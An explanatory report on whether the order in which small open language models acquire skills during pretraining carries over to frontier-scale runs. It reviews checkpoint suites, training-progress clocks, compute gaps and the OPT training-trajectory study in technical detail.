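# Whether the order in which small open language models learn things holds at frontier scale

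## What a developmental ordering is and how model size could change it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its predictions are random at the start of training, but by the end it can write fluent prose, recall facts and do arithmetic. It acquires these abilities at different times, and researchers who study training dynamics try to establish the order. They work mostly with small open models because they need copies of a model from many points in its training, and the developers of the strongest systems seldom release them.

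The order matters because people draw conclusions from it about training in general. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that models with different starting weights, architectures and data acquire linguistic phenomena in a similar order, and inferred a shared inductive bias, meaning a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found common phases in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and suggested that learning may follow a similar path regardless of a model's details. The order also matters in practice. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to catch an undesirable trait while it is forming rather than patch the finished model, which requires knowing when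 to look. If the order is a general property of training, developers can use it to decide when to look during a frontier run, which is a training run that produces one of the most capable models of its time, but it could mislead them if it holds only for models of a few billion parameters.

### Pretraining, checkpoints and loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those predictions. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next tokens more probable. A model's size is its number of parameters, and the length of its training is the number of tokens it processes.

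A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in a training run. A researcher can give the same test to checkpoints saved after 2 billion, 20 billion and 200 billion tokens. A checkpoint suite is a released set of checkpoints from one or more runs, often at several model sizes.

The usual measure of progress is the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. Validation loss is the average loss over text that the developers kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

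### Orderings and transitions

A developmental ordering is the sequence in which a model acquires a given set of skills, strategies or internal structures during training. To determine it, a researcher must first decide what counts as acquiring each one. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) defines a task's emergence time as the first training step at which the model's score passes a threshold. Sorting the tasks by emergence time gives the ordering.

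The threshold can be absolute, such as 80% accuracy for every model, or relative, a fraction of the best score that the same model ever reaches. This choice can change the result. A weak model whose accuracy on a task peaks at 10% passes a relative threshold of one half at 5%, even though 5% accuracy shows little skill, and it never passes the absolute threshold. The spacing of checkpoints also matters. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints from each run, covering up to the first trillion tokens, and two skills learned between the same neighbouring checkpoints appear to be learned at the same time.

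Some skills grow gradually and others arrive in a transition, a change in behaviour or internal structure that is fast compared with the whole run. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, give a precise way to think about this. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and followed its loss on individual tokens of validation text. Typically the loss on a token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted each curve with an S-shaped function:

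ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the position in the run, ℓ_post is the final plateau, Δ is the size of the drop, τ is its midpoint and λ is its sharpness. An ordering ranks items by τ. An item counts as a transition if the width of its drop, on the order of 1/λ, is short compared with the length of the run.

The average loss still falls smoothly because the midpoints are spread across the whole run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They split the loss among groups of related text samples and find that breakthroughs are frequent but hidden by averaging. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence against transitions. An ordering also doesn't depend on transitions, since skills that all grow slowly can still pass a threshold in a fixed sequence.

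Many authors call an ability "emergent" when large models have it and small ones lack it. This is easy to confuse with a transition, which happens within one training run. A sharp jump in ability as model size increases does not imply a sharp jump during training, or vice versa.

### Same order, same time, same mechanism

Two models can learn things in the same order but at different times, as infants often do. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in five countries, and about 90% of them reached five motor milestones in a common sequence. The age of walking alone, however, ranged from 8.2 months at the 1st percentile to 17.6 months at the 99th.

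Even if small and large models learn the same things in the same order and at the same time, they may not use the same mechanism. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes experiments on ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Every model tested began to separate the senses at around the same training step, but the attention heads involved, which carry information from one token to another, differed with model size. In small models, these heads were brittle and seemed to do something as simple as looking one word back. In larger models, they were robust to changes in the position and part of speech of the disambiguating word.

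A study that uses only test scores can therefore support a claim about the order in which models learn things, and perhaps about when they learn them. To support a claim about the mechanism behind that learning, researchers also have to examine the internals of both models.

### Three clocks

Saying when a model learns something requires a measure of training progress. Three measures can be used to compare runs of different sizes: the number of tokens the model has been trained on, the compute used, and the loss reached. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the standard approximation, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

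Within a single run the three clocks advance together, apart from small wobbles in the loss, so the order of skills is essentially the same on all of them. Between runs of different size they come apart, and a published formula is enough to show it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated a law that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for the final loss of a run:

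L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The constants are uncertain, but the general picture has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts behind the original fit and found that its main results held despite sizeable errors.

We can compare a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model, using each measure of training progress in turn.

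| Run | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |
| 10 billion, equal tokens | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.17 |
| 10 billion, equal compute | 10 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.44 |
| 10 billion, equal loss | 15 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |

The larger model has a much lower loss than the smaller one after the same number of tokens, but a higher loss after the same amount of compute, because it has then seen only a tenth as much text. To reach the same loss, it needs less than a sixth of the tokens but 1.5 times the compute. If both models acquire some skill at a loss of 2.37, the larger one acquires it earlier as measured by tokens, later by compute, and at the same point by loss.

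The formula describes finished runs. A checkpoint from the middle of a longer run will usually have a somewhat higher loss than the formula gives, because developers tend to make smaller weight adjustments towards the end, which lowers the loss. But *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) reports the same reversal in real checkpoints of the OPT models, so it isn't just a product of the formula. Larger models scored better at equal tokens, smaller ones (all but the very smallest) scored better at equal compute, and scores at equal loss were close.

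On the loss clock, a value of 2.2 in one model family need not mean the same as 2.2 in another, because loss depends on the validation text and on how the developers split it into tokens.

### Four ways an ordering can fail to carry over

Five of the skills that Liu and colleagues tested are, in roughly the order they report, copying a word, putting it in capitals, turning a verb into its "-ing" form, translating a word, and doing multi-step arithmetic. If a small model learns them in exactly this order, a much larger model could depart from that order in four ways.

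Two skills can swap places in the order. A small model might learn translation before arithmetic while a larger one learns arithmetic first, perhaps because added capacity helps arithmetic more. A different data mixture could have the same effect, so comparisons that change both size and data are hard to interpret. If a swap occurs, the small model's order would incorrectly predict the larger model's order for those two skills, and only a test on the larger model will reveal the error.

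A learner can also skip a step, as did the 4.3% of children in the WHO study who never crawled on hands and knees. In language models, the steps most likely to be skipped are crude intermediate strategies, such as guessing the next word from the previous word alone. A large model might go straight to a better strategy, or it might use the crude one so briefly that it falls between checkpoints. If the checkpoints are widely spaced, the two cases look the same.

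A small model may never learn some of the skills a larger one does. In the formula above, the term that depends on N does not shrink as the model sees more text, so a model with 100 million parameters can never get below a loss of about 2.61, while one with 10 billion can approach 1.98. If a skill requires a loss of 2.3, the smaller model will not acquire it however long it trains. Its ordering may be correct for the skills it does learn, but it can't show where the missing skill belongs. A somewhat larger open model sometimes can.

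Finally, a large model can add steps that no small model reaches. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On four of them, two sets of examination questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. Anyone who had only the checkpoints above that loss would have seen no improvement on those four benchmarks. These researchers already had suitable tests, but nobody may have thought to test for an ability that no available model shows, and the small-model ordering would then leave it out. This is the hardest of the four failures to rule out for frontier models.

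### Putting a number on agreement

The common measure of agreement between two orderings is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of skills and d is the difference between a skill's ranks in the two orderings. Identical orderings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give values near 0.

Suppose the small model learns the five skills in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the large model swaps the last two. The rank differences are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1, so Σd² = 2. With n = 5, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

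With only five skills, chance alone would produce a ρ of 0.9 or more about one time in 24, because five of the 120 possible orderings score that high (the identical one and the four that swap a pair of neighbours). With many skills, ρ can hide a difference that matters. Liu and colleagues used 91 tasks, and swapping one pair of neighbours among 91 leaves ρ at 0.99998, even if an argument depends on the order of that pair. The value is also the same wherever in the sequence the swap occurs.

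Computing ρ requires a convention for skills that a model never learns. Liu and colleagues put all of them in a shared last place. The short formula holds only when there are no ties, so the usual practice with ties is to give tied items their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation on the ranks. Suppose the small model learns the first three skills but not translation or arithmetic. Those two then share rank 4.5, and ρ against the large model is about 0.97. This is higher than the ρ for a small model that learned all five skills but swapped the last two, even though a model that learned neither translation nor arithmetic gives no evidence about which comes first. The value would still be about 0.97 if the large model had learned those two in the opposite order.

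## How far open checkpoints reach and what frontier runs do differently

If a small model never learns translation or arithmetic, researchers need checkpoints saved during a larger model's training to find out which comes first. Some projects publish frequent checkpoints of small models, while others trained much larger models but released few checkpoints.

### The main checkpoint suites

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia in 2023 specifically for studying training, and trained every size on the same text in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI makes the OLMo models. The LLM360 project publishes models, including Amber, Crystal and K2, together with their data and intermediate checkpoints. Apertus comes from a group of Swiss public institutions, SmolLM from the company Hugging Face, and BLOOM from BigScience, an international research collaboration. Meta trained the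 OPT models in 2022.

| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute of largest run | Checkpoints during pretraining | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 154 per model: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, then one every 2.1 billion tokens | Pretraining |
| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5 × 10²² | 360, one every 3.5 billion tokens | Pretraining |
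| Crystal | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²² | More than 100, about 10 billion tokens apart | Pretraining, in phases with more and more code |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | One every 94 billion tokens | Pretraining, long-context, mid-training, post-training |
| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Taken throughout the runs; the basis of the study by Xia and colleagues | Pretraining |
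| BLOOM | 560 million to 176 billion | 366 billion (largest model) | 3.9 × 10²³ | A few per model, widely spaced | Pretraining |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | More than 100, about 10 billion tokens apart | Pretraining and a short second stage |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | All intermediate checkpoints | Pretraining, mid-training, long-context, post-training |
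| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | 4 to 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | A few billion tokens apart | Pretraining, mid-training, post-training |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Intermediate checkpoints at intervals | Pretraining, long-context, post-training |

The compute column covers pretraining only, counted as 6 × parameters × tokens. Two of the releases can be used to check this rule. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that K2 took about 35% fewer operations than Llama 2 70B, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.5 × 10²³ operations for K2 and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2, also a 35% difference. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-parameter model took 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. The rule gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for this phase, or about 300 trillion per second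 for each chip. That is roughly 30% of the chip's rated peak, which is plausible for a period that includes crashes and restarts.

Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how far a suite reaches. OPT-175B has two and a half times as many parameters as Apertus-70B, but Apertus was trained on fifty times as much text, with twenty times the compute. Even OLMo 3 32B probably reached a lower loss than OPT-175B. The loss formula from the first section gives about 1.97 for OLMo and 2.01 for OPT, though it assumes similar training data, and theirs differed.

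*K2-V2* (2025) describes LLM360's 70-billion-parameter successor to K2. The newest release, AMD's Instella-MoE of September 2026, is much smaller but unusually complete. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The model uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, so by the same rule it would have to process about 375 trillion tokens to match the compute of Apertus-70B.

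### The gap in training compute

Frontier developers don't usually publish their training compute, so any comparison depends on estimates. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, gives nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 2.6 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5 (2022). By these estimates, Apertus-70B used more than twice the compute of GPT-3.5 and less than a third of GPT-4's.

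Some leading models took less compute to train than GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of training runs, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, backslashN writes that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

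It therefore makes sense to measure the gap from both ends of the range. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Open run | Compute | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁶ | Orders of magnitude below 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| OPT-175B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 2.2 |

In practical terms, the 1,024-chip cluster behind OLMo 3 32B would need roughly a century to perform 10²⁷ operations at the speed it achieved.

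How worrying these gaps are depends partly on how wide a range of compute researchers have already covered. The Pythia models span 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute and the OPT models span 3.1, each with nearly the same recipe throughout. An ordering that holds across the whole OPT range has held over a bigger change in compute than the step from Apertus-70B to GPT-6 Astra. However, the OPT range ends well below Apertus-70B, so a finding from OPT would have to be extrapolated over another 3.5 orders of magnitude, most of which no single family covers.

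Raw compute can also overstate or understate the gap between open and frontier models. The frontier totals may include a lot of reinforcement learning, in which case the gap in pretraining alone is smaller than the table suggests. But McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which reach a given loss with fewer operations. A frontier model with only 16 times the compute of Apertus-70B may therefore be further ahead than that number implies. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the compute used in the largest runs grows tenfold roughly every 17 months, and the open suites have to grow just as fast to keep the gap from widening.

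### Differences in the recipe

Besides being larger, a frontier run differs from an OPT run in its architecture, data and sequence of stages. Any of these three differences could change the order in which a model learns things, even if size had no effect. Frontier developers publish few details, so the documented examples come mainly from open projects and from companies somewhat behind the leaders. Most of the effects on ordering described here are expected but have not been tested directly.

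The OPT and Pythia models are dense, meaning every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Microsoft AI (2026) describes one such model, MAI-Thinking-1, which has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for any token. Only the active parameters count towards compute, so the model has far more room to store information than a dense model that uses the same compute. It might therefore learn rare facts early relative to skills that need several steps of calculation. Outsiders can look for this effect in Instella-MoE, but in a milder form, because its total parameter count is under six times its active count, compared with almost 29 times for MAI-Thinking-1.

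A small test could also miss the effect. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to training help little in small runs, or even do harm, and help more as compute grows. Davidson illustrates this with mixture-of-experts designs, using invented numbers. If mixture-of-experts designs do follow this pattern, finding the same order in dense and mixture-of-experts models at 10²⁰ operations is weak evidence about runs a million times larger.

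Data selection is a more direct way to change when a model learns a skill. A model can't learn to balance brackets in code before it has seen code, and it usually learns common patterns before rare ones. Ettinger and colleagues started from 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, adjusted the proportions of different kinds of material, and repeated documents they judged to be higher quality. Each of these choices changes how often a given pattern appears in training. Among the open suites, Amber and Crystal allow a rough comparison because they are the same size, but Liu and colleagues class Amber as oriented towards natural language and Crystal towards code. Synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, could further compress the sequence in which skills appear, because worked solutions that set out every step contain multi-step reasoning seldom found on ordinary web pages. Developers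 disagree about how to use synthetic data. The later stages of OLMo 3 include such worked reasoning, whereas Microsoft AI did not train MAI-Thinking-1 on the outputs of other companies' models.

Mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on a smaller and more selective data mixture, lets developers choose when much of this material enters training. In OLMo 3 it lasts 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the length of the main phase, and concentrates on code, mathematics, question answering, instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. A skill that appears during this stage may be a result of the data rather than a sign that the model was otherwise ready to learn it.

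*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of general text and trained it further on mathematical text. They then gave every version the same short round of training on example answers and tested it on school-level word problems. The version without the mathematical stage solved 6% of the problems, the version with 50 billion tokens of mathematics solved 19%, and the version with 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of general text solved 21%. Accuracy on general tests fell as the mathematical stage grew longer, although mixing in general text reduced the loss. A stage that the developers scheduled therefore improved one skill and weakened others, and an ordering that records only when a model first passes a threshold would show the gain but not the decline.

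OLMo 3's mid-training also makes its checkpoints harder to treat as a single sequence. Ettinger and colleagues ran two mid-training runs side by side for the 32-billion-parameter model and then merged the resulting weights. The merged model is not a later checkpoint of either run, and anyone tracking a skill across checkpoints has to choose which run to follow. Frontier developers may train their models in more complicated ways. Someone replying in the thread that backslashN started guessed, from published loss figures, that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models and release several versions along the way. If so, there may be no single run with a beginning and an end to compare with Pythia's.

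Many developers train on long contexts next. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. Training on very long stretches of text takes a lot of compute, so developers often add it near the end. OLMo 3 32B trained on 100 billion tokens in this stage and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion, after which both could handle 65,000 tokens. A model can hardly learn to find a detail tens of thousands of tokens back before such a stage, however easy the skill might be, and a developer who used long documents from the start could get a different order. Suites like Pythia have no long-context stage, so they can't be used to tell where this ability belongs in the order.

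The last big difference is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Microsoft AI reports long, steady gains from it for MAI-Thinking-1. Reinforcement learning could change the order in which skills appear without teaching the model anything new. Suppose that, after pretraining, a model solves one kind of problem in 10% of attempts and another in 30%, and that reinforcement learning covers only the first kind. The first could then reach an 80% threshold while the second never does.

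Qi and colleagues' results fit that picture. They sampled 16 answers to each problem from a 1-billion-parameter model. Beyond about four passes through the training examples, the share of problems with at least one right answer fell sharply. Among those problems, the share of answers that were right kept rising, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They tested only one reinforcement learning method, on models of at most 4 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about whether the much longer frontier runs create new skills.

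Post-training can also change how models of different sizes compare. After 80 billion tokens of pretraining and the same later stages, Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model was slightly worse at mathematics than their 1-billion-parameter model. After 160 billion tokens, the larger model got 26% of the problems right and the smaller one 14%, taking the most common of 16 answers. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 35% and 23%. Xia and colleagues had found larger OPT models ahead of smaller ones at equal token counts, but they studied only pretrained models.

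Reinforcement learning creates a further problem for using pretraining loss as a clock. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss can't be used to mark when a model learned something during that stage.

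### Limits of the saved checkpoints

Even a complete suite can miss the earliest part of training. Pythia is the exception, because its developers saved ten checkpoints in the first 512 steps, or about 1 billion tokens. Amber's first checkpoint comes after 3.5 billion tokens and SmolLM3's after 94 billion, which is almost a third of a Pythia model's whole run. If a model already has a skill at its first checkpoint, researchers can tell only that it learned the skill some time before.

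This problem gets worse as models grow, because checkpoints spaced closely enough for a small model may be too far apart for a large one. In the first section's equal-loss comparison, the small model took 100 billion tokens to reach the same loss that the large model reached in 15 billion. Saving a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens would produce four checkpoints of the small model before it reached that loss and none of the large model.

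The choice of checkpoints can also obscure the order in which a model learns things. Liu and colleagues say they sampled roughly one checkpoint per 20 billion tokens. But 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 50 billion tokens apart over a trillion-token run, and 15 billion apart over Pythia's 300 billion. The spacing probably differed between their models, which makes small differences in emergence time hard to interpret.

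A checkpoint from halfway through a run has not had the final decay of the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, so it differs from a model whose training was planned to stop there.

Qi and colleagues tested the difference. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a full schedule, and compared them with checkpoints from the same points in a run of 160 billion tokens. Before the mathematics tests, they trained all four for one pass on 100,000 example answers. The general tests are multiple-choice and need no such preparation. For mathematics, the table gives the share of problems on the two easiest levels of the MATH benchmark for which at least one of 16 sampled answers was right.

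| Model | General tests | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The checkpoints trail the full runs by only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points on the general tests, but at 40 billion tokens they solve little more than half as many of the mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing decay and to the repetition of data in the full runs. The checkpoints also trail when scored on a single answer per problem, but every score there is below 4%, so this is weak evidence.

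The missing decay lowers scores in mathematics much more than in general knowledge and common sense, so a sequence read from mid-run checkpoints may place mathematics too late. This unevenness is the main difficulty for a study of ordering, because an equal effect on every skill would delay them all without changing their order within a run. The long run's mathematics scores fall between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while its general scores rise by three points. Someone with only those two checkpoints might conclude that the model was losing mathematical ability, but the full runs show that ability holding steady.

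Comparisons between suites have the same problem. Liu and colleagues examined the first trillion tokens, which cover an entire Pythia run, including the learning-rate decay, but only the first fifth of OLMo 2 13B's run of about 5 trillion. The Pythia model's last checkpoints are therefore finished models, while the OLMo checkpoints at the same token counts come from a stage when the learning rate was still high. Researchers can reduce the mismatch by training a checkpoint a little further while lowering the learning rate to near zero, then testing the result. Doing this for every checkpoint is affordable at 1 billion parameters but expensive at 70 billion.

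## One recipe at many sizes: the OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters

Differences in data, schedule and tokenizer make it hard to compare one suite with another. Xia and colleagues avoided most of these problems by studying a single family, Meta's OPT models. Their study, revised in 2023, covers six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a 1,400-fold range. Every model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer. Only 180 billion of those tokens were unique, so the models saw some text more than once.

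OPT's developers supplied the intermediate checkpoints.

| Parameters | Checkpoints studied | Tokens seen by first checkpoint | Tokens per parameter, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 36 | 1 billion | 2,400 |
| 1.3 billion | 22 | 2 billion | 231 |
| 6.7 billion | 21 | 4 billion | 45 |
| 13 billion | 18 | 8 billion | 23 |
| 30 billion | 18 | 8 billion | 10 |
| 175 billion | 32 | 8 billion | 1.7 |

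The recipe was not quite constant, since batch sizes and learning rates varied with model size. The number of training tokens per parameter differed more, as the last column shows. The smallest model saw a very large number of tokens for its size, while the largest saw fewer than two per parameter. By comparison, Apertus-70B saw more than 200 tokens per parameter.

### Settled tokens and tokens that get worse

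A model can get worse at predicting some tokens even while its average perplexity falls, so Xia and colleagues began with individual tokens. They took 50 passages from books, about 102,000 tokens in all, and recorded the perplexity of each token at every checkpoint. Then they picked a starting point, such as 10% of the way through the run, and fitted a straight line to the rest of the series:

PPL_i / PPL_j = α + β(i − j)

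Here j is the starting checkpoint, i is a later one, and β is the average change per checkpoint relative to the starting perplexity. They classed a token as upward, meaning the model was getting worse at predicting it, if β was positive and statistically significant (p < 0.05). They classed it as downward, meaning the model was still learning it, if β was negative and significant. They classed it as stagnated if it had no significant trend and its first and last perplexities were both within 5% of the series' geometric mean.

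The researchers treat stagnated tokens as already learned. A token that the model predicted badly throughout training would also count as stagnated, but most stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the ends of words, which are easy to predict. About 60% of tokens fell into one of the three classes. The rest fluctuated too much to classify, and their average curves differed between model sizes.

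Tokens whose perplexity had leveled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training had also leveled off in the larger models, while tokens that had leveled off in the 175-billion-parameter model by the same stage were still improving in smaller ones. We would expect this if the larger model had learned nearly everything the smaller one had, and more. But the comparison uses the average perplexity of each group of tokens, which can hide individual tokens that break the pattern.

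The results for upward tokens, which a model gets worse at predicting as it trains, are more surprising. Xia and colleagues found that larger models also got worse at the 1.3-billion-parameter model's upward tokens but then recovered, a form of double descent. On the 6.7-billion-parameter model's upward tokens, only the 175-billion-parameter model recovered. The 175-billion-parameter model got worse at its own upward tokens from early in training. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter models began to get worse at those tokens only at the end of training, and smaller models were still improving on them.

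These results fit a single sequence in which predictions improve, get worse and then recover, with larger models getting further through it. Someone who had only the small 1.3-billion-parameter run would wrongly conclude that training permanently damages these predictions. The researchers found no pattern in the tokens' parts of speech or positions in the text, so what the tokens have in common remains unknown.

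The same curves almost coincided across model sizes when plotted against validation perplexity instead of compute. The exception was the tokens selected because the 1.3-billion-parameter model was getting worse at them. On these, that model differed from the larger ones even at equal perplexity. Part of this gap could come from the selection, because choosing tokens whose perplexity rose in one run also selects for that run's random fluctuations, which other runs don't share.

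### Text that only small models favour

Larger models give a higher probability to almost any text a person has written. Xia and colleagues looked for text to which larger models give a lower probability. They first tried passages with between 20% and 100% of the tokens replaced by random ones, and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but larger models predicted all of it better, even the purely random sequences.

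So they generated text from two models together. At each step they took the small model's probability for every possible next token, subtracted the large model's, discarded negative results, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the text begins "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that", and, to use invented numbers, the small model gives "great" a probability of 0.3 and "bad" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Subtraction leaves 0.2 for "great" and a negative number for "bad", so "bad" is discarded. When the procedure was run with the 125-million and 30-billion-parameter models, it continued this opening with "great". The passage then described someone who wakes a sleeping husband and finds that she is still asleep herself. The text is grammatical, but it makes little sense and has no basis in fact.

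On these passages, perplexity rose with model size across all six finished models, including the four that weren't used to generate them. GPT-Neo models, which another group trained on different data, showed the same trend, so a quirk of the two OPT models that generated the passages can't explain it.

During training, the smallest model kept improving on this text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse. Xia and colleagues saw the four larger models only get worse. They concluded that every model first learns to favour such text and that larger ones later move away from it, but they inferred the early improvement in those four models.

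The 175-billion-parameter model could easily have gone through the same phase before its first checkpoint, though it may also have skipped it. By that checkpoint, it had already used more than three times the compute of the entire 1.3-billion-parameter run. The loss formula from the first section, which is only a rough guide this early in a run, gives it a loss of about 2.4 there, already below the 2.7 at which the smallest model finishes.

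The same texts produced the clearest exception to the rule that models with equal perplexity behave alike. Models of different sizes assigned these passages different probabilities at the same validation perplexity. They also differed on passages generated the opposite way, by subtracting the small model's probabilities from the large model's. They largely agreed on text generated from either model alone or from the sum of the two models' probabilities. The researchers had chosen the subtracted texts to separate a weak finished model from a strong one, not to separate models of equal perplexity.

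### Task accuracy at equal perplexity

Xia and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection. Each question came after two worked examples, and the model's answer was whichever option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Models of different sizes had similar average accuracy when their validation perplexity was the same.

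They then looked at 18 tasks individually. On 12 of them, fully trained models improve steadily with size. On the other six, fully trained models score poorly until they reach a certain size and then jump. Accuracy on these six climbed steeply once validation perplexity fell below 8. Training made the right and wrong answers more probable together until about that point, and then the gap between them widened. This happened in the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models. Small models never reach perplexities that low, so the comparison between sizes rests mainly on the largest models for the skills learned last.

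Within a single training run, the curve for each of these six tasks rose gradually, though with a lot of noise. The researchers found no abrupt transition in anything they measured, whereas earlier work on induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns) did find one.

From these results they concluded that models of different sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order. The evidence supports a looser version of that claim. An average over 74 tasks is weak evidence about order, because if one model learned translation before arithmetic and another learned arithmetic first, their average scores could still match at every perplexity. The 18 individual curves are better evidence, and they broadly lined up across sizes, but the study did not calculate emergence times or a rank correlation. The study does show that easy predictions settle first at every size,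 that many tokens go through the same rises and falls, and that average task performance follows perplexity.

The researchers warn that averaging may hide patterns in individual tasks, that they tested no tasks in which the model writes its own answer, and that the link with perplexity could be weaker between models with different data or architectures. Training was also short by present standards, and the 175-billion-parameter model was trained on so little text for its size that the study can't show what a model that large learns later in a long run.

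### Loss as a shared clock

The OPT results suggest the stronger idea that a model's loss determines what it can do, whatever its size. If that were exactly true, models of every size would learn skills in the same order. Each skill would have a threshold, the loss at which a model reaches the passing score. As the loss fell during training, the model would acquire the skill with the highest threshold first, then the next highest, and so on until training stopped.

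Models of different sizes could learn skills in the same order even if they did not acquire each skill at the same loss, or threshold. If a larger model acquired every skill at a loss 0.1 lower than a smaller model did, the order would be unchanged. Two skills would switch places only if their thresholds shifted by different amounts and the difference was larger than the original gap between them.

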